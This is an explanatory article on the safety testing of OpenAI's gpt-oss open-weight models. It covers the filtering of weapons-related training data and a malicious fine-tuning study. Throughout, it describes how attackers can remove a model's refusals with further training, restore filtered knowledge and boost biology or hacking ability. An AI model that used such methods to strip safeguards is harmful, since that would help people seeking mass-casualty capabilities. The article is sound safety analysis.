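# OpenAI's gpt-oss models: filtering of weapons-related training data and estimates of worst-case misuse

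## What was released in August 2025, and why do open weights need a different safety test?

gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b are language models that OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, released on 5 August 2025. They are open-weight models: OpenAI published their parameters (the billions of numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine what it writes), so that anyone can download a copy, run it on their own machines and train it further. OpenAI normally keeps its parameters on its own servers and sells access to the model. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), it had released no open-weight language model since GPT-2, which dates from 2019.

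The worry was that someone would retrain the models to help develop a biological weapon or break into computer systems, and that OpenAI could do nothing about it afterwards. The company took two precautions before the release. It kept some material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons out of the models' training text, and it fine-tuned the larger model (trained it further on selected tasks) to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it.

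### The two models

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 116.8 billion parameters for the larger model and 20.9 billion for the smaller. Both models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. Each processing block of the 120b model contains 128 small sub-networks, of which four handle any one fragment of text, so about 5.1 billion parameters are active at a time. OpenAI also stored most of the parameters in a compressed form, so the 120b model fits on a single data-centre graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the 20b model runs on a machine with 16. Training the larger model took 2.1 million processor-hours on Nvidia H100s, and anyone who downloads the weights gets the result of that training for free.

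Both models read and write only text, which limits their use in laboratory work that depends on images. OpenAI trained them to reason at length before answering, with three settings for effort, and to use tools to search the web, open pages and run Python code. The models are released under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets people use, alter and resell them.

At release, the natural comparison for gpt-oss was with o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models that OpenAI had launched in April 2025 and kept on its own servers. The table gives scores that OpenAI published with gpt-oss. The scores for the gpt-oss models are all at their highest effort setting.

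| Test | o3 | o4-mini | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025, with tools), % | 98.4 | 99.5 | 97.9 | 98.7 |
| PhD-level science questions (GPQA Diamond, no tools), % | 83.3 | 81.4 | 80.1 | 71.5 |
| Expert-level questions (Humanity's Last Exam, with tools), % | 24.9 | 17.7 | 19.0 | 17.3 |
| Competition programming (Codeforces, with tools), rating | 2706 | 2719 | 2622 | 2516 |
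| Software engineering (SWE-bench Verified), % | 69.1 | 68.1 | 62.4 | 60.7 |

OpenAI's announcement slightly overstated these results. It said the 120b model matches or exceeds o4-mini on competition programming and does better on competition mathematics, but OpenAI's own charts show the model slightly behind on both. The model card's wording, "approaches o4-mini", is about right. The gap was wider on factual recall. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that the models answered without browsing, gpt-oss-120b got 16.8% right, gpt-oss-20b 6.7% and o4-mini 23.4%. OpenAI attributed this to size, since smaller models hold less knowledge of the world. A browser makes up for some of this missing knowledge.

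The gpt-oss models are sixteen months old, which is old by the standards of late 2026. The research group Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models of 2026 have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, is about a system that can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

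### Why refusals are weak evidence about an open model

A model like gpt-oss is trained in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict what comes next in text, using trillions of fragments, and picks up most of its knowledge of subjects such as chemistry or French. Post-training then shapes how it uses that knowledge. OpenAI gave gpt-oss examples to imitate and then used reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model's attempts are scored and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. During post-training, OpenAI also trained the models to reason about its safety policies and refuse requests that break them. The CBRN filters were applied earlier, to the pretraining data, to limit what the models could learn.

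Further training can remove a model's tendency to refuse without removing its knowledge. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) criticize earlier open-weight releases on this ground in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's account of its fine-tuning study. The developers of Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 had estimated possible harm by reporting how often their models refused unsafe prompts. Those rates describe the model as released but reveal little about how it will behave after someone retrains it. People had already published "uncensored" versions of many open models by then. The released gpt-oss model scored 0.0 on one set of long-form questions about biological threats because it refused to answer, so the score doesn't measure how much biology it knows. When the OpenAI team ran a further round of RL that rewarded compliance, refusals of unsafe prompts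 fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities.

Refusals matter more on a hosted service because other defences back them up. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for tracking capabilities that could cause severe harm and deciding what safeguards they require, describes several ways to stop a malicious user. The model may refuse and resist attempts to trick it, monitors may catch the abuse early, or the company may give access only to people it trusts. Once the weights are published, OpenAI no longer sees the conversations or chooses the users, and others can train the model to stop refusing.

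A company can patch or switch off a hosted model that turns out to be more dangerous than it thought, but it can't recall open weights, so the tests before release are the last ones that can change its decision. OpenAI had planned to release its open model in July 2025, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed it for more testing of what he called high-risk areas. "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," he wrote in a post reproduced in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Hits Pause on Its Meta Killer*. His colleague Aidan Clark said, "This one can't be deprecated," meaning withdrawn from service, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

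OpenAI's policy already covered this. Under the Framework, releasing weights is one of the changes that can call for a new assessment, and testers should try to draw out everything a plausible attacker could, which for published weights includes fine-tuning. The title of the fine-tuning paper uses the phrase "worst-case", but OpenAI regards any one-time effort of this kind as a lower bound on what a model can do, because techniques for getting more out of models keep improving.

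### What "High capability" means

The second version of the Framework, dated 15 April 2025, governed gpt-oss. It addresses "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the Framework again.

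OpenAI monitors three kinds of capability most closely, which it calls Tracked Categories: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). It had moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to a lower tier for further study, partly because nobody can fully examine nuclear weapons development without classified information. The fine-tuning study therefore did not test those capabilities, although the training-data filters covered them.

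Each Tracked Category has two thresholds, High and Critical, and only High was at issue for gpt-oss. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, so help to experts does not count toward High. Known threats exclude new pathogens, which fall under Critical. "Counterfactual" means help beyond what the person would have had with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. Because that date is before ChatGPT, a model can be rated High even if a rival chatbot already gives the same help.

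A model reaches the High threshold in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale. It could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. A model reaches the High threshold in self-improvement if its effect, compared with 2024, is equal to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

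Nobody can test the biological definition directly, because that would mean watching novices try to make a weapon. OpenAI relies mostly on proxy evaluations, which safely test skills that a harmful project would need, such as finding the mistake in a laboratory protocol. For each evaluation, it sets in advance a score that would suggest the model may meet the definition. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of OpenAI leaders, weighs the results with other evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides.

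OpenAI has committed not to deploy a model rated High until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the associated risk. The company can neither monitor nor withdraw a model once its weights are public, so the only workable safeguard seems to be that the model never acquired the dangerous knowledge and could not easily acquire it later. A High rating would therefore probably have stopped the release of gpt-oss.

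OpenAI's closed models were already close to the High threshold in biology. In the system card for o3 and o4-mini, which launched in April, OpenAI (2025) reported that its Safety Advisory Group had placed both models below High in all three categories. But it also wrote that several biology evaluations showed its models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices, and that it expected models to cross the threshold in the near future. In July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a relative of o3 that can browse the web and run code for a user, and announced in the *ChatGPT agent System Card* that it would treat the model as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and called the decision precautionary.

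These two judgements made o3 the benchmark for OpenAI's later measurements of gpt-oss. If a fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse than o3, it was presumably below High as well. That inference is reasonable, but o3 was near the threshold, and the threshold depended partly on how cautious OpenAI chose to be.

### Absolute and marginal risk

Because of the 2021 baseline, the High threshold comes close to measuring absolute risk, which is the total risk a model poses regardless of what else is available. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already allow. If five published models can each give a novice serious help towards a known biological threat, a sixth of equal ability is dangerous in absolute terms but adds very little marginal risk. A model that falls short of High could still add some marginal risk if it is the best open model for biology released so far.

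Wallace and colleagues gave more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases to how much risk a model adds beyond models already available. Their stated reason was that the company cannot intervene after an open release. But irreversibility seems a reason to worry about total risk at least as much as added risk. The better argument for focusing on added risk is that withholding a model protects few people when an attacker can already download an equivalent one.

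The Framework allows such reasoning only in limited cases. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first judge that doing so does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, then acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. OpenAI did not need this clause for gpt-oss because it found that the model was below the High threshold.

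OpenAI first tested gpt-oss-120b without any hostile fine-tuning, and the model stayed under the warning scores in all three Tracked Categories. OpenAI then asked whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to High capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity (absolute risk), and whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology (marginal risk). It answered no to both questions, and the Safety Advisory Group endorsed its answer to the first.

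The study's scope was narrow. OpenAI fine-tuned only the 120b model, which Wallace and colleagues call gpt-oss. They left out self-improvement because the model was far below High there and a little more training was unlikely to change that. The model card limits the marginal question to biology, where gpt-oss was strongest. Wallace and colleagues do not claim to settle how risky the release was, a decision that also involved threat models and available safeguards. They set out to measure how gpt-oss compared with existing models, how much further its performance could rise with stronger elicitation (the effort made to draw out a model's full ability), and how easily someone outside OpenAI could achieve the same gains.

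## What was filtered from the training data, and did it reduce what the models know?

Of the precautions OpenAI took with gpt-oss, the pretraining filters were the most likely to keep working after someone retrained the model. OpenAI has published only a few sentences about them, spread over three documents, plus one experiment that tested a different measure.

### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI reused filters from GPT-4o, a model for text, images and sound that it launched in May 2024. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the company removed data that could contribute to harmful content or information hazards. It used its Moderation API, which labels text as hateful, violent and so on, and its "safety classifiers", programs that score how likely a document is to belong to a category. OpenAI's examples of the data it removed are sexual abuse material, hateful content, violence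 and, last, CBRN. It did not say which tool filtered the CBRN material.

In the same passage, OpenAI wrote that most effective mitigations come after pretraining, because filtering "alone cannot address nuanced and context-specific harms". For example, a description of how a virus enters a cell may help a medical student or, in principle, an attacker, and a classifier works only from the description. OpenAI therefore treated filtering as an extra layer of defence. That made sense for GPT-4o, which OpenAI also protected with refusals and monitoring. Neither is dependable once a model's weights are public, so filtering became the main remaining defence for gpt-oss.

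A year later, OpenAI wrote in the gpt-oss model card that it had reused GPT-4o's CBRN filters to screen the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". The data consisted of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), with a focus on science, mathematics, code and general knowledge. The data ran to June 2024, while GPT-4o's ended in October 2023, so the filters probably had to screen some text newer than anything in GPT-4o's training set. OpenAI did not mention tightening the filters for a model it could not recall after release.

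Wallace and colleagues repeat this account and add that OpenAI also roughly halved the amount of training data it drew from several biology-related datasets.

OpenAI has not published:

- how many documents the filters removed, or what share of the total
- how much hazardous text they missed, and how much harmless text they removed by mistake
- which topics they covered within biology, or how they treated chemical, radiological and nuclear material
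- the score at which a classifier rejected a document
- which biology datasets it downsampled, and how large they were

Without these figures an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI removed a few thousand explicit documents or a large part of virology.

OpenAI's later system cards add nothing on this point. The GPT-5 card, released the same week as gpt-oss, mentions "rigorous filtering" and gives sexual content involving minors and personal information as examples of what OpenAI filters for. The cards for GPT-5.5 (April 2026) and GPT-5.6 (July 2026) use nearly the same wording. The phrase "harmful or sensitive content" in these cards may well cover weapons material, but OpenAI does not name CBRN, though it did for GPT-4o.

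METR (2025), a research organization that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed OpenAI's fine-tuning study before the release but does not report checking the pretraining filters. The detailed data description it received covered the fine-tuning tasks. OpenAI limited the review to better elicitation and additional evaluations that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days.

### Why halving a dataset is not the same as filtering it

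As an invented example, suppose 200 documents in a training set contain the same hazardous fact. A filter that catches 95% of them leaves 10, whereas halving the dataset leaves 100. If OpenAI did both, about 5 would remain.

A model tends to learn a fact better the more often it appears in the training data, but each further mention adds less. A model trained on 100 mentions of a fact may know it almost as well as one trained on 200, while a model trained on 10 may know it poorly or not at all. An experiment that finds no effect from halving the number of mentions is therefore weak evidence about a good filter, which would remove far more of them.

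Halving a biology dataset removes ordinary biology at the same rate as hazardous biology, whereas a filter that works can remove mostly the hazardous part. Developers often train on a valuable dataset more than once, so OpenAI may have halved the data without deleting any documents, by showing the model each one once instead of twice. It did not explain whether it did this or deleted documents.

Wallace and colleagues also leave unclear how much biology text OpenAI removed in total. In the caption to the experiment described below, they write that gpt-oss had "half as much bio-related pre-training data" as o4-mini, but in the body of the paper they write only that OpenAI downsampled "several" datasets. General web pages and books also contain a lot of biology. If OpenAI didn't downsample those, the total fell by less than half, and the experiment tested even milder filtering than the caption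 suggests.

### The comparison with o4-mini

The experiment compares gpt-oss with o4-mini, which does about equally well on general benchmarks such as GPQA (science) and AIME (mathematics). OpenAI had not downsampled biology data for o4-mini in the same way, so if downsampling had reduced what gpt-oss knew, o4-mini should have done better on biology.

Wallace and colleagues gave o4-mini and gpt-oss the same anti-refusal training so that refusals would not distort the comparison. They had expected o4-mini to score higher in biology, but found that the biology performance of gpt-oss was "actually not off trend" and concluded that downsampling had no substantial effect.

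That conclusion is plausible, but it is about downsampling. The section on the experiment is headed "Impact of filtering bio-related data", and its closing sentence refers to "pre-training filtering", but downsampling is the only difference in data that the team describes. The team doesn't mention whether o4-mini's training text had passed through the CBRN filters. If it had, the experiment could not have detected any effect of the filters, because they had been applied to both models' data. If it had not, the experiment tested filtering and downsampling together, and the result would count against both only as far as the two models were otherwise comparable.

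OpenAI did not build gpt-oss and o4-mini as a matched pair. It has never published o4-mini's size, architecture or the composition of its training data. Unlike gpt-oss, o4-mini can work with images. The heavy emphasis on science in gpt-oss's training data may have made up for some of the biology that OpenAI left out.

The general benchmarks are also an imperfect control. GPQA includes biology questions, so a loss of biological knowledge would lower the score that is supposed to measure everything else. Equal scores on GPQA and AIME also do not mean equal knowledge, because both tests reward long reasoning. o4-mini recalls facts better than gpt-oss, as measured by SimpleQA, so gpt-oss would be expected to score lower on biology even without downsampling. It did not, which slightly strengthens the evidence that downsampling had little effect, unless the biology tests rely more on reasoning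 than on recall.

Two models are too few to establish a trend. The team would have had to plot general ability against biology scores for many models and check whether gpt-oss fell below the line. Comparing two models can reveal a large gap, but a gap of a few points could be noise, since Wallace and colleagues warn that some of their evaluations have margins of error several points wide.

In *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model (GPT-oss-120b)*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a group that studies the risks of advanced AI, wrote that the model did not seem substantially worse at any biology task. He had hoped that OpenAI would filter virology text in a way that greatly lowered scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions, but he saw no sign of this. He guessed that the filtering did very little, but gave a 40% chance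 that it had a big effect. He was unsure whether OpenAI had done any more filtering than it had for GPT-4o.

The virology scores are better evidence about the filters than the o4-mini comparison, because a CBRN filter should affect virology more than most subjects. They show that a model trained on filtered data can still do well on difficult virology questions. But they don't show how much better an unfiltered gpt-oss would have done, and Greenblatt's natural comparisons, o3 and o4-mini, may have had the same filters. The published evidence doesn't seem to justify an estimate much more confident than his 40%, in either direction.

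A commenter on Greenblatt's post thought that OpenAI had tuned gpt-oss heavily towards well-known benchmarks, and that the model did worse than o4-mini on private or unconventional tests. Greenblatt found this plausible. If this is true, the two models are less alike than their similar scores on general benchmarks suggest. The biology result could then mean either that gpt-oss is better at biology than its general ability would predict, or that the same tuning also raised its biology scores and hid a loss of knowledge.

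Another commenter, who had been studying data filtering, welcomed OpenAI's use of it but thought it hard to draw strong conclusions from so little detail. OpenAI had not disclosed how much effort it put in, how much data it removed or how sophisticated its methods were, and the commenter expected a company could share far more without giving away trade secrets. The commenter had not known that OpenAI filtered GPT-4o's data, and found it interesting that the company was using the "same" filters a year later.

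### What the result means for an attacker

OpenAI drew two lessons from the o4-mini comparison. The first was that filtering "did not lead to easy wins". The second was that if the extra biology text in o4-mini's training made no visible difference, an attacker who continued pretraining gpt-oss on biology might not gain much quickly either.

The reassuring lesson applies, at best, to kinds of text that were already common in gpt-oss's training data. In the invented example, going from 100 copies of a fact to 200 may change little, but going from 10 or none to 200 could change a lot. An attacker trying to undo the CBRN filters would look for documents missing from the training data, and the comparison with o4-mini provides no evidence about those.

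Wallace and colleagues acknowledge in their list of limitations that many harmful capabilities "come from synthesizing world knowledge, rather than reasoning". They add that further pretraining, for example on the documents the CBRN filters removed, might raise the model's abilities beyond what RL achieved, but they did not try it.

OpenAI did not put the filtered documents back into training and measure what the model gained. This matters because reinforcement learning is a poor way to teach missing facts. It can reward a model for a fact only if the model produces it, whereas pretraining on a document exposes the model to the fact directly. OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning did include some specialist question sets, and it trained the model to use a browser, which can supply information that anyone can find online.

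OpenAI can claim both that its filters gave real protection and that its fine-tuning scores represent the worst case only if it shows that the removed knowledge is hard to restore. Otherwise, if the filters removed important knowledge, an attacker might restore it and do better than the fine-tuned model, so that model was not the worst case. If they removed nothing important, filtering did not make the scores too low, but it also gave little protection.

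OpenAI was better placed than any attacker to find out, because it had the filters and the original data. It could presumably have collected the rejected documents and trained gpt-oss on them. An attacker would have to find or write a similar collection.

### Models trained with and without a filter

The best evidence that filtering can work comes from outside OpenAI. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained several language models from scratch, some on filtered text and one on the same text unfiltered. This design lets researchers attribute a difference in knowledge to the filter, which the o4-mini comparison does not.

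Their models each had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens. To build the filter, the team used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. They then flagged every training document that contained at least two of these terms. The stricter of two filters removed all flagged documents, which made up 8.42% of the main training set and 9.36% of a smaller, higher-quality set used at the end. The weaker filter treated the main set the same way but removed flagged documents from the final set only if a classifier also rejected them, which came to 4.96% of that set. Filtering with the classifier took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

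O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. When they posed the questions without showing the answer choices, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss of ability outside biology.

They then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning each model on the documents from which they had drawn the key terms. They went through the collection twice, for about 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this for more than ten times as long as models protected only by safeguards added after pretraining, which other researchers have usually broken within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not bring the knowledge back either, although it quickly undid the safeguards added later.

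| | gpt-oss-120b | Deep Ignorance, stricter filter |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 116.8 billion | 6.9 billion |
| Training text | "trillions" of tokens | 550 billion tokens |
| Filtering method | classifiers reused from GPT-4o, details unpublished | list of key terms |
| Share of documents removed | unpublished | 8.42% of the main set, 9.36% of the final set |
| Comparison model | o4-mini, a separately developed model | the same model trained without the filter |
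| Attempt to restore the missing knowledge by training on text | none published | up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens |

A stricter filter might succeed where OpenAI's experiment found no effect, and the simplest reason is that it removes more. OpenAI's experiment tested halving the relevant data, while O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly everything that their key terms could identify. They chose to remove too much rather than too little, accepting that they would lose harmless biology text too.

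OpenAI had reason to filter more sparingly, because it wanted a model that was good at science and useful in medicine. On HealthBench, a test built on realistic conversations about health, OpenAI reports 57.6% for gpt-oss-120b, close to o3's 59.8% and above o4-mini's 50.1%. This suggests that OpenAI had not removed the life sciences wholesale from the training data, but the evidence is indirect, since a model can give sound advice to patients without knowing much about dangerous pathogens.

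The size of the training set also matters, because a filter that misses 5% of hazardous documents leaves ten times as many in a set ten times as large. If 2,000 documents contain the fact in the invented example, 100 get through the filter, the same number that remained after the earlier halving. A larger model may also be better at working out a missing fact from related material. A filter strict enough for a small research model could therefore be too loose for gpt-oss.

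O'Brien and colleagues also help explain why OpenAI's general caution about filtering need not apply to weapons knowledge. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because a model needs no precise information to be rude or willing to help with a crime. Technical knowledge comes from a small number of documents, so a model trained without them has little to draw on. On this view, CBRN knowledge is one of the more promising targets for a filter.

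The results of O'Brien and colleagues have clear limits. The models were much weaker than gpt-oss and had not been trained to follow instructions, and their knowledge of biology was tested only with multiple-choice questions. The attack used only 300 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the models' training data. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* puts the cost of the attack's 10,000 steps at about $200, and its author knew of no rigorous study of how such resistance changes with model size. O'Brien and colleagues agree that an attacker could afford to train for longer. They expect good data to be harder to get, and point out that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. The attacker OpenAI imagined could easily afford that, with at least a million dollars to spend on computing alone.

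Filtering also does little to limit a model that can look things up. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it and did well. An additional safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing when a forbidden topic comes up prevented this, but it failed when the researchers both fine-tuned the models and gave them the passage. OpenAI built gpt-oss to browse the web, so filtering can at most deprive it of knowledge that is hard to find online or that a person must already understand to search for.

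### The training run that would settle the matter

To measure the effect of its CBRN filters, OpenAI would need to train the same model twice, once on filtered text and once on the same text unfiltered. It would have to replace the removed documents with unrelated text, so that both models were trained on the same amount, and give both the same post-training and anti-refusal training. Two more models, with and without the filters but with the biology datasets halved, would separate the effect of filtering from that of downsampling.

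It could then test all of them on biology, first without a browser to measure what they had learned, and then with one to measure how much of the difference matters in practice. Finally, it could continue pretraining the filtered model on the rejected documents and record how much text it needs to match its unfiltered counterpart. A control model trained on the same amount of ordinary biology text would show whether any gain came from the rejected documents in particular.

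Doing this with the 120b model would be expensive, at 2.1 million processor-hours for each copy. OpenAI says the 20b model needed almost ten times fewer, so a twin of that model would take a little over 200,000, or roughly half a million dollars at an assumed rental price of $2 to $3 an hour. The result might not carry over exactly to the larger model, which holds more knowledge, but it would directly measure the effect of the filters OpenAI used.

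If the gap between the twins was large and closed only after long training on rejected documents, the filters would have given real protection. If it closed quickly, the filters would have delayed an attacker only briefly, and OpenAI's fine-tuning study would have understated the worst case. If there was no gap, the filters would not have reduced how much hazardous biology gpt-oss learned, as far as the tests could measure.

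## What kind of attacker did OpenAI simulate, and how?

OpenAI's researchers simulated an attacker to find out what one could do with gpt-oss. They trained a nearly finished copy of the model to comply with unsafe requests and to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI calls this malicious fine-tuning (MFT). The results are reassuring only if a real attacker could not do much better.

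### The attacker's skills and budget

Wallace and colleagues imagined an adversary who knows machine learning and has strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning. They can collect specialist data on a dangerous subject and spend heavily on computing, for example a seven-figure dollar sum. They cannot build a model like gpt-oss from scratch, but they can do a lot of post-training on an existing one.

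That budget is large relative to the cost of training gpt-oss itself. At $2 to $3 an hour, the 2.1 million processor-hours OpenAI used to train the 120b model would cost about $4 million to $6 million, also a seven-figure sum. Even $1 million would buy a sixth to a quarter of that computing. The attacker's inability to train such a model must therefore come largely from a lack of expertise, data, and money for the experiments that precede a successful run. Wallace and colleagues do not report how much computing their own malicious runs used, so it is unclear whether those runs came close to the attacker's assumed budget.

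The simulated attacker probably had better training methods than most real attackers would. The team used OpenAI's most effective internal RL methods and the software that trains its commercial reasoning models. OpenAI calls this software "field-leading" in the model card.

The High threshold in biology concerns help to novices, but a skilled attacker is still relevant because a skilled group could retrain gpt-oss and publish the new weights for novices to download. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of their training data probably took more expertise than a novice would have. They think this brings the result closer to an upper bound on how much the model could help a novice.

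The threat model leaves out better-resourced groups. METR notes in a footnote that OpenAI did not ask it to consider them, and gives the example of a biology start-up that extensively retrains the model and releases the weights for others to build on. Such a company might mean no harm. Wallace and colleagues accept that training for general scientific skill can also produce dangerous abilities, but they simulated only what their imagined attacker could afford.

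The threat model also excludes governments and rival AI developers. Leaving out those that can already train a better model matters little, because they don't need gpt-oss. The more serious omission is a group that has tens of millions of dollars and good biologists but would still find it easier to start from gpt-oss than from scratch.

### Removing the refusals

Other researchers had already removed the safeguards of open models with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. OpenAI instead used reinforcement learning (RL) for its anti-refusal training. The resulting model, which OpenAI calls a helpful-only model, refused almost no unsafe prompts.

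This kind of training can make a model more obedient but also less capable, and so less useful to an attacker. Wallace and colleagues report that "mild" adjustments to the training settings prevented this loss of capability on general tests such as GPQA. An attacker with the skills they assume could presumably make the same adjustments.

OpenAI also used the helpful-only model as a control. The released gpt-oss had refused the long-form questions about biological threats, so any version that answered them would have scored much higher. By testing this model, which had extra training only to stop refusals, OpenAI could separate the effect of compliance from the effect of further training in biology.

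### Training the model in biology

OpenAI first tried malicious fine-tuning on o4-mini and shared the preliminary results with METR and other reviewers. For gpt-oss, it started from a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved shortly before training ended. The team judged this copy similar in ability to the released version, though its scores are not exactly comparable with those in the model card. OpenAI does not explain why it used the checkpoint, but doing so presumably let the team begin before the final version was ready.

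More RL made sense for an attacker who could afford post-training but couldn't afford to train a new model. gpt-oss had already been through extensive RL on a broad range of tasks, and continuing with the same methods could change its behaviour while largely preserving its ability to reason. For the same reason, Wallace and colleagues expected the model to improve in the areas they targeted, but didn't expect its general ability to change dramatically. They used the model's highest reasoning effort setting in both training and testing.

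The biology run relied on web browsing and specialist data. gpt-oss could already use a browser, but the team wanted it to browse better because OpenAI had previously found that browsing substantially raised scores on tests of biological risk. A real attacker would also have access to the web. During training, the model alternated between reasoning, using the browser and reading the results, so it could learn when to search and how to use what it found.

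The training material came from several places:

| Source | What it contained |
|---|---|
| Public question sets | Biology questions from GPQA, biology and chemistry questions from WMDP, and laboratory problems from LAB-Bench and BioLP-bench |
| OpenAI's internal sets | A biology translation set, multiple-choice questions on organic chemistry, and exercises on tacit knowledge made with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy |
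| Synthetic data | Laboratory protocols from the internet into which o3 had inserted errors |
| Browsing tasks | Tasks that OpenAI had used to train Deep Research, its tool for researching questions on the web |
| Anti-refusal data | The material OpenAI had used to make the helpful-only model |

Tacit knowledge here means practical know-how that scientists often pass on in person and seldom write down. The last row shows that OpenAI trained the model to comply and to do biology in the same run, rather than one after the other.

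Much of this material consists of questions that researchers wrote to test models. These are convenient for RL, which requires scoring each attempt, because the model's answers can be checked against known ones. A textbook may contain more biology, but it doesn't provide a way to score the model's attempts.

OpenAI added the protocol exercises because its early experiments had shown that the model fell furthest short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. METR had also recommended training data closer to ProtocolQA, a test of this skill. It considered the test especially important because o3 had beaten the expert baseline on the three other biology tests but not on this one. The skill matters especially for novices, who may follow written instructions and still be unable to tell why an experiment failed.

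OpenAI created the exercises by having o3 introduce mistakes into existing protocols, then trained gpt-oss to identify them. This was an easy way to make many problems with known answers. But o3's mistakes may differ from those people make in the lab, especially mistakes in physical technique, so a model could become good at spotting o3's errors without improving as much on real ones. For one of its tests, OpenAI had scientists with doctorates write the errors, but it does not describe doing so for the training data.

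A separate cybersecurity run trained the model on hacking-competition puzzles, with a command-line terminal and a browser.

### What OpenAI left out

Wallace and colleagues had another reason for leaving out AI self-improvement. The model's ordinary training had already included many software engineering and research tasks, so they expected further training to reveal little hidden ability. This argument is reasonable for an attacker who makes modest additions to the model. OpenAI tested the released model and the helpful-only version on its self-improvement benchmarks but, unlike in the other two areas, did not check the argument with a training run.

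OpenAI also left several stronger methods untried in the areas it did test. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets were fairly small and covered the relevant skills incompletely, because collecting good data takes careful expert work. Their scaffolds, the software that gives a model tools and organizes its work, were basic. Other researchers had got better results from scaffolds that track progress and divide a task among several agents. The team also lists possible ways to improve performance, including specialist software, combining gpt-oss with other models, and having a second model choose the best of many answers. They did not restore the documents that the CBRN filters had removed.

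OpenAI tested whether using more computation to answer questions would improve the model's results in biology. It had the model answer multiple-choice questions several times independently and took the most common answer, but this brought no further improvement. OpenAI also tried supervised fine-tuning in cybersecurity, with little effect, but doesn't report trying it in biology. This is a notable gap because reinforcement learning is a poor way to teach a model facts it lacks.

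According to Wallace and colleagues, most of the improvement in biology came from compliance and browsing, so the specialist data seems to have added relatively little. gpt-oss may already have been close to the limit of what further training could achieve, or the data may have been too limited to take it further. The study's results are consistent with both explanations.

Fine-tuning attacks are also hard to test exhaustively. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that even a standard attack can vary in its algorithm, its length and the size of each update to the model, and that the choice of training data can greatly change the result. People can also alter a model without ordinary fine-tuning, for instance by merging it with another model or removing some of its parameters. OpenAI's runs therefore cover only a few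 of the many possible attacks.

OpenAI kept the weights of its fine-tuned models private. Publishing them would have spared an attacker the work of fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that even describing the method might help attackers, but they consider the risk acceptable because their paper gives only general details. Withholding the weights was sensible, but it prevents outside researchers from examining the models or seeing how easily they could be improved.

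### Earlier practice and later tests

The study was a clear advance on the refusal rates that developers of open models had mostly reported before, and OpenAI's researchers hoped that others would use it as a guide. But in March 2026, Casper and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, gpt-oss was still the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests from before its release. Developers had no standard procedure for such tests, and most of their technical reports omitted them. Casper and colleagues warned that this can encourage safeguards that make a released model look safe but do little once someone alters it.

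OpenAI does not appear to have published a second study of this kind. It released two more open-weight models later in 2025, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which classify text according to a safety policy that the user supplies. Both are fine-tuned versions of the original gpt-oss models, as Neowin's *OpenAI unveils new open-weight models for AI safety* explains. An attacker could already retrain the originals, so repeating the study would probably have revealed little.

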